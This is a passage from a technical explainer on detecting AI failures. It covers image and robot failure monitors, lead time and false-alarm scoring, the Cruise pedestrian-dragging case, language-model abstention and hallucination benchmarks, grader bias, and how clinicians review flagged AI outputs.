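On noisy images, the image monitor leaves no residual hazard because it rejects virtually every image. That is sensible under heavy noise, when the network is wrong on 82% of them, but under light noise the network is right on 68%, and the monitor rejects nearly all of those too. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruptions are rare. Whether it is acceptable also depends on having a fallback that works in the same conditions, such as a pilot who can see the runway.

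The image monitor offers no such protection against medium frosted blur. It rejects a smaller share of the failures than of the correct outputs, so the failure rate is slightly higher among the images it accepts than among all images.

The internal-state monitor, the most selective on ordinary images, does worst under heavy noise. It rejects 46% of the correct outputs but only 6% of the failures, which raises the selective risk from 82% to 89%. This is possibly because it examines the boxes the network draws, so it has nothing to check when noise hides the runway and the network draws no box. An extra rule that rejects any image without a box would catch those failures, since every test image contains a runway.

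## Failures that unfold over time: robots and vehicles

A robot or a vehicle acts many times per second, and each action changes the situation it faces next. It cannot always pause, whereas an X-ray report can wait while a radiologist checks it. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that an early mistake, such as misreading an instruction, may do no harm until the robot touches something much later. Each step can look competent while the risk builds up. A detector therefore has to detect the problem early enough for the fallback to work.

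### Detection time and lead time

A *run*, also called an episode, is one attempt at a task from start to finish. *Detection time* is the moment of the first alarm in a run that fails. *Lead time* is how long before the harm that alarm comes:

lead time = time of harm − time of first alarm

The alarm has to come early enough for the fallback to work. Engineers investigating an accident for the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) estimated that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. Braking to a stop from about 18 mph then takes just over a second. A monitor therefore has to raise the alarm several seconds ahead if it hands control to a driver, but can raise it later if it applies the brakes itself.

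*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) counts a failure as detected if the alarm sounds at any point in the run. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection for robot arms, expresses detection time as a share of the run and gives a missed failure a value of 1. The average of these values can mislead. Suppose the harm always happens halfway through the run. A detector that flags half of the failures at 0.2 and misses the rest has an average detection time of 0.6, the same as a detector that flags every failure at 0.6, after the harm has happened.

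A more useful figure is the share of failures that the detector flags with enough lead time. To calculate it, someone has to mark when the harm happened in each failed run, not just whether the run failed.

### Scoring by step or by run

Suppose a robot carries a cup in two runs of 100 steps each, at ten steps per second. In the first run, the cup starts to slip at step 61 and hits the floor at step 80. The tester labels steps 61 to 100 as failing, and the detector sounds an alarm from step 76 to the end. The second run succeeds, but the detector sounds a false alarm at step 30. The robot needs one second to put the cup down safely.

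| Scoring method | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| By step | 25 / 40 = 63% | 1 / 160 = 0.6% |
| By run | 1 / 1 = 100% | 1 / 1 = 100% |
| By run, with at least one second of lead time | 0 / 1 = 0% | 1 / 1 = 100% |

The alarm at step 76 comes 0.4 seconds before the cup lands, which is too late. Scoring by step hides this because 21 of the 25 correctly flagged steps come after the cup has landed. It also makes the false alarm look negligible, although a false alarm that stops the robot ruins the whole run.

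### How false alarms add up

If a detector has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 500 steps is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^500 = 39%

At ten steps per second, a run of 500 steps takes less than a minute. To keep the chance of a false alarm to 5% per run, the false-alarm rate per step would have to be about 0.01%.

However, steps are rarely independent. Successive camera images are almost alike, so whatever causes a false alarm in one will probably cause another in the next. If false alarms come in bursts of ten steps, the same rate of 0.1% per step produces false alarms in only about 5% of runs.

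The same dependence makes failures easier to miss. Suppose a detector recognizes a failure at half of all steps. If the steps were independent, it would miss the failure ten times in a row in about one case in 1,000. If the ten images are nearly identical, it could miss all ten in close to half of cases. Testers therefore cannot calculate either rate for a run from the rates per step, and have to count whole runs.

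Some systems could wait for several alarms in a row before stopping. That removes isolated false alarms but not long bursts of them, and every extra step of waiting reduces the lead time.

### Reading a robot's internal state

Vision-language-action models control a robot directly from camera images and a written instruction. *SAFE* puts their success rate at 80% to 90% on familiar tasks but only 30% to 60% on new ones, so a detector is needed most on tasks it has no examples of.

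The detector, also called SAFE, reads the numbers in the model's last internal layer at every step. In one version, a small network converts them into a value between 0 and 1 and adds it to a running total. The total rises faster when the run resembles earlier failures, so a high total means failure is likely, the reverse of a confidence score. A second version uses a network with a memory of earlier steps. The researchers trained both versions on runs labelled only as successes or failures, with no labels showing when anything went wrong.

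The threshold varies during the run. The researchers set it with a conformal method, using successful runs of familiar tasks, so that at most a chosen share of new successful runs should ever cross it. This directly limits the rate of false alarms per run, without assuming that steps are independent. But it relies on new runs resembling the earlier ones, which is doubtful for an unseen task.

The researchers tested SAFE in four simulated combinations of robot model and task collection. They kept three of the ten tasks out of training in one collection and one of the four in the other. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting failures, calculated from the highest score in each run.

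| Detector | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| SAFE, running total | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| SAFE, with memory | 0.823 | 0.770 |
| Distance to the nearest stored steps | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.803 | 0.675 |

The four detectors were almost equally good on familiar tasks, so a test on those alone would not have shown SAFE's advantage. How much performance dropped on unseen tasks also depended on the robot model. With π0-FAST, the running-total version's AUROC fell from 0.90 on familiar tasks to 0.80 on unseen ones, but with π0, a related model, it stayed at about 0.73.

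Scores based on output probabilities, which are hard to beat on images, did poorly here. On the two robot models that provide such probabilities, the best of these scores had an AUROC of 0.56 on familiar tasks and 0.62 on unseen ones. This may be because a model can assign high probability to each movement while the task as a whole goes wrong.

The researchers also marked by hand when each failed run went wrong. On average, SAFE raised the alarm early in the run, potentially before the failure. This average does not show how many alarms left enough time to step in.

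### Changed scenes and instructions

Even a familiar task can look different in use. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE with clutter, new objects, different lighting and other changes. They then built an improved version, also called SAFECAST, by adding runs with altered scenes or reworded instructions to the data used to train the detector and set its threshold.

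They compared the two detectors by F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), averaged over nine threshold settings. The table includes a trivial detector that raises an alarm in every run.

| Robot model | Alarm in every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
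| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four settings. But on the real robot with π0, the trivial detector, which always raises an alarm, scored higher than both, and neither beat it at any threshold. F1 does not count successful runs that correctly raise no alarm, so it favours constant alarms when most runs fail. Constant alarms scored 0.73 here, which means that about 58% of the runs failed. The detectors may still be useful, but judging that requires the false alarm rate as well as F1.

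Rajaprakash and colleagues also report a "ROC-AUC", which rose from 0.26 to 0.38 in that setting. Unlike the usual failure AUROC, it counts only the area covered by the thresholds they tried, so a value of 0.5 does not mean chance and the figures are not comparable with those from *SAFE*.

The real-robot tests also had few runs for setting the threshold. π0 succeeded in only 14 runs under the original conditions. Another successful run under those conditions has a 1 in 15 chance of scoring higher than all 14, so even with the threshold at their highest score, the lowest false alarm rate that can be guaranteed is about 7% per run. The altered scenes and instructions supplied nine more successful runs.

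In simulation, pooling every kind of alteration, including lighting and table texture, generally gave worse results than using only extra objects and reworded instructions. Dang and colleagues had found a similar result when they set thresholds on a mixture of threats.

### Detectors that need no failed runs

Failed runs are slow to collect and cannot cover everything that might go wrong, so *Robot-WATCHDOG* uses only expert demonstrations. Its best detector tracks the objects in the camera image and measures how far each object's path is from the nearest expert path. It adds a penalty if the objects' movements relate to each other differently than in the demonstrations, which helps it detect a cup in the wrong place relative to a plate even if the cup's own path looks normal. Because it tracks only the centre of each object, it cannot detect whether the cup is upside down.

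The researchers scored this detector at each step of six tasks from two datasets. Its average precision was 0.81 on both datasets, compared with 0.44 and 0.35 for the best existing methods.

They also set the threshold with a conformal method, using expert runs they had held back. At a nominal false alarm level of 5%, the detector flagged 0.2% to 3% of normal steps, and at a nominal level of 99%, it flagged 10% to 15%. The researchers describe this as a mismatch, but the nominal level refers to runs and the measured rates refer to steps. If the detector flags 3% of normal steps and all runs are the same length, false alarms could affect anywhere from 3% to 100% of normal runs, depending on how the alarms cluster.

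Agia describes Sentinel, a monitor that combines two detectors because some failures are more urgent than others. The robot plans a sequence of movements, carries out the first few and plans again, so successive plans overlap. The first detector, STAC, compares the overlapping parts and raises an alarm if the plans keep changing, since an erratic robot may soon hit something. The second uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the robot is making progress. It can be slower because a stalled robot rarely needs immediate help.

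Together, the two detectors caught more than 97% of failures in simulated and real tasks. This is a detection rate per run, so it does not measure how many alarms were false or how much time they left to respond. STAC's performance also varies by robot model. On unseen tasks, *SAFE* reports that STAC had an AUROC of 0.85 with π0-FAST but only 0.48, about chance, with π0. Those tests sampled 10 plans per step to save time, whereas STAC's original tests used 256.

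### The Cruise collision

On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then started moving again with the pedestrian trapped underneath. The investigation report that Cruise filed with a California regulator includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The table gives Exponent's timeline, measured from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

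| Time | Event |
|---:|---|
| −2.9 s | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car sends its first braking command |
| 0 s | Its front bumper hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a second stop |
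| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, after dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet |

The car's software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side collision. It located the impact using the last tracked position of the object the car had hit. Just before the collision, the laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the tracked position was wrong. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map made the software reject the position.

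Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a monitor that looks only for broken components would not have helped. A useful monitor would have had to check the car's assessment of the collision.

If a tester scored this case by run, the wheel check would count as a successful detection because it raised an alarm during a failure. It did limit the harm, since the car might otherwise have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet (Koopman, 2024, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*). But the alarm came about 4 seconds after the car had started moving again, so its lead time was about −4 seconds. The case would count as a miss if the tester instead measured the share of misjudged collisions that the system flags before the car moves again.

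The remote staff who served as the human fallback could not have prevented the second movement either. The car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving off, and they connected when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval to move. Waiting for approval would have blocked a lane for a short time, which is much less harmful than dragging someone, so by Chow's rule even a small chance that the car had misjudged the collision would justify the wait.

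Lead time also matters for the first impact. Exponent calculated that, to avoid the pedestrian, the car had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which is when the pedestrian landed in its lane. Koopman concludes that an immediate response would have prevented the impact, while Exponent thinks it may have been unavoidable. On either view, a detector that waited until the pedestrian was in the lane left no time for any further delay in braking.

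At 4.8 seconds before contact, the car's predictions were already consistent with a collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian, but its software did not account for that possibility. An alarm then would have left 4 seconds to request braking. Whether such an alarm is practical depends on how often the same pattern appears at crossings where nobody gets hurt.

Ordinary driving provides very few collisions for testing the monitor. The collision was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. A tester would have to stage or simulate collisions, including some in which the sensors stop detecting the person, and count how often the car moves before the monitor raises an alarm. To have evidence that the monitor catches at least 99% of misjudged collisions in time, the tester would need about 300 such collisions without a miss.

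## Language models: knowing when not to answer

A language model can act as its own failure detector by replying "I don't know" instead of answering, which researchers call *abstention*. A separate detector can also score each answer and withhold those with low scores. Both are harder to test than a detector for X-rays, because someone first has to decide which free-text answers are wrong.

### Labelling free text

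A correct answer can be worded in many ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model may output "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", but only the first exactly matches the reference answer "Paris".

A long answer can also be partly wrong. If a reply about a medicine makes five independent claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, all five will be right only about 90% of the time. The tester has to decide whether to count a reply with one wrong claim as a failure or score each claim separately. Most studies avoid this problem by using short factual questions, so their results may not apply to long answers.

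People do not always agree when grading answers, even short ones. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) had two people grade the same model's answers. The graders' Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.88 on trivia and 0.75 on ambiguous questions.

Human grading is slow, so most researchers use an automatic grader. Some graders count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, and others compute how similar the two are in meaning. The most common kind is another language model prompted to judge the answer. Ilia and Aziz reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 61 used an automatic grader, but only 14 of the 61 checked the grader against human judgement.

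### When the grader and the detector share a bias

ROUGE-L, a common word-matching grader, combines the share of the answer's words that match the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 because five of its six words are not in the reference. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the grader marks this correct answer as a failure.

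Suppose a detector gives lower confidence scores to longer answers. It flags the six-word answer because of its length, and the test counts this as a detected failure.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that failure AUROC is systematically distorted when a confidence score and the grader judging the answers share a bias. They compared eight confidence scores using seven graders. Answer length, which does not depend on what the answer says, did well as a confidence score under graders based on shared words or text similarity, but came last under language-model graders. The language-model graders also agreed best with people on 450 answers.

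A researcher can exploit such differences by choosing a grader that favours their preferred score. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) counted how often each of 14 scores ranked in the top three. Answer length ranked in the top three in 31% of cases when they averaged over several language-model graders, but in 56% when they picked the grader that favoured it most. They recommend calculating the result separately with several language-model graders and averaging. Using four graders instead of one roughly halved the random variation.

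Random grading mistakes do not favour any particular detector, but they do hide differences between detectors. If half of the answers are wrong and the grader mislabels a share p of all answers at random, then

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

A grader that is right 98% of the time would lower a detector's measured AUROC only from 0.90 to 0.88 when failures are common, but much further when they are rare. Among 1,000 answers with 50 failures, the grader would on average label 49 real failures and 19 correct answers as failures, and the measured AUROC would fall to about 0.79. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that its language-model grader agreed with a human on 98% to 100% of sampled answers. Even this agreement may be too low to test a detector on a model that rarely fails.

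Ilia and Aziz found that grading mistakes usually lower the measured performance of the best detectors most. On trivia answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the best confidence score had an AUROC of 0.92 when measured against human labels. Even with the more accurate graders, that AUROC fell by 0.11 on average, while the worst score's AUROC fell by 0.07 from 0.69. Graders of similar accuracy also produced different rankings of the detectors. A tester should therefore have people label a sample of answers and check that the automatic grader and the human labels rank the detectors in the same order.

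### Four signals of a wrong answer

#### Token probabilities

A model writes its answer one *token* (a word or word fragment) at a time and computes a probability for each. The simplest confidence score multiplies these probabilities together. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer scores 0.73 and a ten-token answer scores 0.35, so this score has the length bias described above. Taking the cube root of the first score and the tenth root of the second gives 0.9 for both. But a token may still have a low probability only because the model could have worded the same fact differently.

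#### Stated confidence

A developer can also ask the model for the percentage chance that its answer is correct. In a variant called P(True), the developer asks the model whether its answer is true and reads the probability of the token for "true". Asking for a percentage is easier with a rented model, because many providers do not reveal token probabilities.

#### Agreement between repeated answers

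*Semantic entropy* measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning:

1. Ask the question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks each token.
2. Compare the answers in pairs and group those that mean the same.
3. Find the share of answers in each group, and calculate the entropy of these shares.
4. Flag the answer if the entropy is high.

Suppose a model answers the question about France five times, with four differently worded versions of "Paris" and one "Madrid". The result depends on how the detector groups them:

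| Grouping | Group sizes | Entropy |
|---|---|---:|
| By exact wording | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 |
| By meaning, correctly | 4, 1 | 0.50 |
| By meaning, but with short and long versions of "Paris" apart | 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 |
| By topic, with "Madrid" in the same group as "Paris" | 5 | 0 |

The last two rows show mistakes that real comparison tools make. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) reports that a general text-similarity model gave pairs of contradictory answers an average similarity of 0.91. Another common tool, which judges whether one sentence implies another, gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length.

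Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement on answers to the same question, teaching it to place two correct answers close together and a correct and an incorrect one far apart. Substituting it into existing detectors improved 120 of 126 results. The best version had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. The replacement processes each answer once instead of comparing every pair, so ten answers take 10 runs instead of at least 45.

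As with repeated predictions on images, entropy does not detect an error that the model makes every time. Five answers of "Madrid" have an entropy of 0 even if Madrid is wrong.

#### Internal activity

A small classifier can also detect signs of failure in the numbers a model computes internally, much as SAFE does for robots. The developer records the numbers from one layer while the model answers questions with known answers, then trains the classifier to tell correct answers from wrong ones. This requires access to the model's inner layers.

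The classifier can also learn the grader's mistakes. If the grader marks long answers as wrong, the classifier may learn to flag long answers, and a test that uses the same grader will count those flags as correct.

### Which signal works best

Ilia and Aziz used human labels to compare seven scores, none of which was a classifier of internal activity. The table gives failure AUROC on 100 trivia questions. "Agreement" is the share of repeated answers that do not contradict the original one.

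| Model | Best score | Middle score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Stated confidence, 0.92 | Semantic entropy, 0.76 | Agreement, 0.69 |
| Llama, 3 billion | Token probability, 0.88 | Stated confidence, 0.79 | Agreement, 0.67 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Agreement, 0.82 | Length-adjusted token probability, 0.72 | Entropy without grouping by meaning, 0.67 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | Agreement, 0.73 | Length-adjusted token probability, 0.56 | P(True), 0.49 |

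Agreement was the worst score for both Llama models and the best for both Qwen models. Across 12 combinations of model and question set, no score came first more than three times. Entropy without grouping by meaning came last in nine of them, which supports comparing meanings instead of wordings. These are small, older models, and 100 answers per combination give imprecise results, so developers should compare several signals on the model they will use.

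*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies small language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as where to send a customer's message. Its detector combines several measures of how the model spreads probability across the options. For the smallest model, it also checks whether the answer changes when the options appear in a different order.

Researchers chose thresholds meant to keep selective risk below 10%, then changed the data, for example by adding unfamiliar topics or removing the correct option. Selective risk exceeded 10% in 3 to 5 of 27 tests with the combined score, compared with 5 to 15 with the highest probability alone. The statistical guarantee did not cover the changed data, so the combined score could not rule out violations.

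### Why accuracy rewards guessing

A model can abstain only if its developers have not trained it to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that the usual tests encourage guessing. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. Developers choose between models partly by these scores, so they tend to favour models that guess.

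The paper proposes stating a confidence target t in the question and scoring answers as follows:

- a correct answer earns 1 point
- "I don't know" earns 0 points
- a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points

If an answer has probability p of being right and the stated target is t, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t). This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so the marking scheme applies Chow's rule: answering scores better on average than abstaining only above the target. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right then gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

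OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows apply the scoring rule to the post's figures, in points per 100 questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
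| Score with a 50% target (penalty 1) | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a 75% target (penalty 3) | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the other model but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. With either penalty it scores far worse, and a model that always abstained would outscore both. However, neither model was told about the penalties before it answered.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in the version published in *Nature* in 2026, tests how models respond when the question states the scoring rule. The researchers gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple detector that generates two answers, has the same model check whether they are consistent, and abstains if they are not.

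When the question did not mention scoring, the detector lowered the accuracy of all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its share of wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would therefore give GPT-5 a lower score with the detector, even though the detector removed two thirds of the wrong answers and only one seventh of the correct ones.

When the question stated a penalty, the detector improved every model's score. Even with the penalty stated, the models remained overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the detector, so they would have done better by never answering.

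#### How often a model guesses

A tester can also measure guessing directly by taking the questions a model does not answer correctly and calculating the share it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. In OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, this guess rate is 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini (26 of 78) and 99% for o4-mini (75 of 76).

Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first has a guess rate of 59%, so it answers 236 of the other 400 questions incorrectly and abstains on 164, which makes 28% of its answers wrong. The second has a guess rate of 4%, so it answers 16 incorrectly and abstains on 384, which makes 3% of its answers wrong.

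Reports should give accuracy alongside the guess rate, because the guess rate alone does not show how far a user can trust an answer. If a model with a 4% guess rate answered only 100 of the 1,000 questions correctly, it would give wrong answers to 36 of the other 900, and 26% of its answers would be wrong. The guess rate also does not show how many questions the model declined but could have answered correctly.

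### Errors with unequal costs

A wrong answer to a practice algebra problem usually does little harm, but a wrong medicine dose could kill someone. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) cannot distinguish between such errors if it counts every failure equally.

Suppose two systems give the same ten answers, including a wrong algebra result with a severity of 1 and a wrong dose with a severity of 50. The first system ranks the algebra error second by confidence and the dose error ninth. The second system swaps them. Both have failures at ranks 2 and 9, so their AURC is identical. But a user who accepts the five most confident answers gets the algebra error from the first system and the dose error from the second. Their AUGRC is also identical unless developers weight failures by severity.

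Weighting errors by cost solves this problem but ignores the value of correct answers. Lei and colleagues compare an answer that has a 10% chance of being right and an error cost of 0.1 with one that has a 90% chance and an error cost of 1. Their expected costs are 0.09 and 0.10, so cost-weighted AURC favours the first, although it is very likely to be wrong.

Their alternative, *UtilityAUC*, gives 1 point for a correct answer or an appropriate refusal. It subtracts the cost of each wrong answer and 2 points for each unnecessary refusal. It then averages the score over all levels of coverage and rescales it so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 the best. If a question has an answer and a mistake would cost L, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is at least

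(L − 2) / (L + 1)

This is 50% for a penalty of 5 and 94% for a penalty of 50. For penalties of 2 or less, the model should always answer.

The benchmark has 15,000 questions. Half have answers, and the other half require a refusal because, for example, they lack essential information. Language models estimated the costs by comparing questions in groups of four. On a sample of 1,500 questions, their order had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the order given by human annotators. Lei and colleagues tested 20 models, including these five:

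| Model | Answerable questions answered correctly | Other questions refused | UtilityAUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.6% | 90.4% | 0.820 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% | 82.1% | 0.748 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered the most questions correctly of all 20 models but scored lower than GPT-5, because it also answered many questions that it should have refused. Letting models reason for longer raised accuracy on answerable questions for all four models tested, but it also made them refuse fewer of the questions they should have refused. MiMo V2.5's UtilityAUC fell from 0.748 to 0.691.

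These rankings favour cautious models partly because half of the questions require a refusal, which is probably far more than in ordinary use. The order of the models changed little when the penalty for unnecessary refusals was between 0.5 and 4, but substantially when it was 16 or more. A hospital would need to use its own mix of questions and its own penalties to rank the models for its purposes.

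The main comparison used only each model's decision to answer or refuse. On a subset of 3,000 questions, Lei and colleagues also ranked the responses by confidence. Ranking by stated confidence raised UtilityAUC by 0.029 to 0.065 across five models. Ranking by token probabilities raised it by 0.011 to 0.068 on the two small models where they were available. Ranking by agreement among five answers made little difference on the same two models (−0.015 to +0.002), possibly because a model can give the same unfounded answer each time to an unanswerable question.

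### Training models to rank their own answers

Developers can also train a model to give more useful confidence scores. The usual training method for mathematics and programming rewards correct answers and ignores confidence. A later method also penalizes high confidence in wrong answers and low confidence in correct ones, which improves calibration. But calibrated scores don't necessarily rank correct answers above wrong ones, so *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on AURC instead.

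RLSR ranks a batch of answers by stated confidence and gives more weight to the more confident ones. In a batch of four, the weights from least to most confident are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. Each answer scores plus its weight if correct and minus its weight if wrong, so the penalty for a wrong answer is about eight times as large at the top of the ranking as at the bottom. The model still answers every question, and a threshold then determines which answers to withhold.

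Luo and colleagues report a substantially better trade-off between risk and coverage than with either earlier method, both on tasks like those in training and on others. However, the reward has two weaknesses. First, an answer with a 60% chance of being right and one with a 99% chance both earn the most, on average, at the top of the ranking. The reward pushes the 99% answer up more strongly, but it may still not separate the two well. Second, the reward gives confident answers the most weight, so grading mistakes on them do the most damage during training.

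### A biomedical test of abstention

*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested whether 57 models would abstain when asked how much was known about each of 200 invented microbial species. The researchers explicitly allowed "NA" as the answer for an unknown species. The models gave "NA" in 66% of cases and made up an answer in 33.6%.

The rate of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct. The larger gpt-5 made up answers slightly more often than gpt-5-nano, at 2.5%. But "NA" was the right answer to every question, so a program that always returned "NA" would have scored 100%. Mixing in real species would show whether a model abstains only when it should.

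There is less evidence from patient care. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reviewed 21 sources, only five of which had tested models or collected other data. A hospital that wants a language model to abstain on difficult questions would therefore have to test the model on the hospital's own cases, with clinicians grading both the answers and the abstentions.

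## From test results to use: reviewers, later checks and rules

A flagged failure still does harm if the fallback does not correct it. In the worked example, detector A flags 400 of the X-ray model's 500 failures. If radiologists correct 80% of the flagged failures, they fix 320. The other 80 and the 100 that the detector missed still go out, for a total of 180 wrong reports.

share of failures corrected = detection rate × correction rate = 80% × 80% = 64%

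The *correction rate* is the share of flagged failures that reviewers put right. Raising either rate to 90% would leave 140 wrong reports, so a hospital can gain as much from better review as from a better detector. Reviewers can also spoil readings that were correct:

| | Wrong reports |
|---|---:|
| No detector | 500 |
| Detector A, perfect reviewers | 100 |
| Detector A, reviewers correct 80% of flagged failures | 180 |
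| The same, and reviewers spoil 5% of the 600 false alarms | 210 |

The correction rate has to be measured on flagged failures, because images that confuse a model can be hard for people too. A radiologist who reads 95% of ordinary X-rays correctly may do worse on those images. A hospital can measure the rate by mixing known failures into the cases for review. If reviewers correct 80 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is 71% to 87%.

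### What reviewers see

Reviewers can do worse with a wrong suggestion from the model than with no suggestion. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) asked 302 people, more than half of them dermatologists, to sort images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. Seeing the AI system's probabilities raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. In a further test with 155 people, the researchers altered the probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis whenever the system's top answer was right. The median gain of 9.5% became a median loss of 6.3%, and the faulty output misled experts as well as beginners.

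When the system disagreed with an expert's first diagnosis, the expert changed it in about 30% of cases if they had been confident in it and 54% if they had not, although both figures have wide margins of error. Reviewers are probably least confident about flagged cases, so a wrong suggestion could do the most damage there.

One remedy is to hide the model's answer when the detector flags it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute breathing failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the AI system gave a separate prediction for each condition. The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. They saw, at random, either all the predictions or a version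 that replaced the potentially harmful ones with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician.

For conditions with potentially harmful predictions, the clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw the predictions. Hiding the predictions partly restored their accuracy. But when clinicians knew the system had withheld a prediction, they left conditions untreated more often than they had without AI. This effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error for these patients.

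The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may have affected that comparison. The test also favored the detector, since about 89% of the hidden predictions were wrong. Only 40% of the readings that detector A flags are wrong, so hiding all of them would also hide 600 correct ones from radiologists.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) compared ways of passing deferred cases to people, using data from wildlife conservation. People judged best when they knew that the system had deferred but did not see its prediction. Both studies support hiding the model's answer, at least until the reviewer has formed an opinion. But the study of clinicians shows that, even with the answer hidden, reviewers may not work as they would without an AI system, so a hospital should measure the correction rate with the exact message and screen it plans to use.

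### Referral in simulations and in clinics

Most estimates of how well people and AI work together come from old records. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a system with two thresholds. The AI system decided on mammograms it scored as confidently normal or confidently suspicious, and a radiologist decided on the rest. The table shows results for two screening sites that supplied no training data. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

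| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI system alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI system with referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

Radiologists and the AI system together did better than either alone, and the AI system correctly cleared 63% of the mammograms by itself. But for the referred mammograms, the simulation reused decisions that radiologists had made years earlier in ordinary work, so the result depends on them reading a batch of uncertain cases just as well. Google DeepMind (2023) reported a similar gain for CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on an AI tool and when to defer to a clinician. In one hypothetical scenario with British mammograms, it cut false positives by 25%.

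A later version of the German system has gone into use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women at 12 sites. With the system, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The radiologists chose whether to use the system for each examination, so the researchers had to adjust statistically for differences between the two groups.

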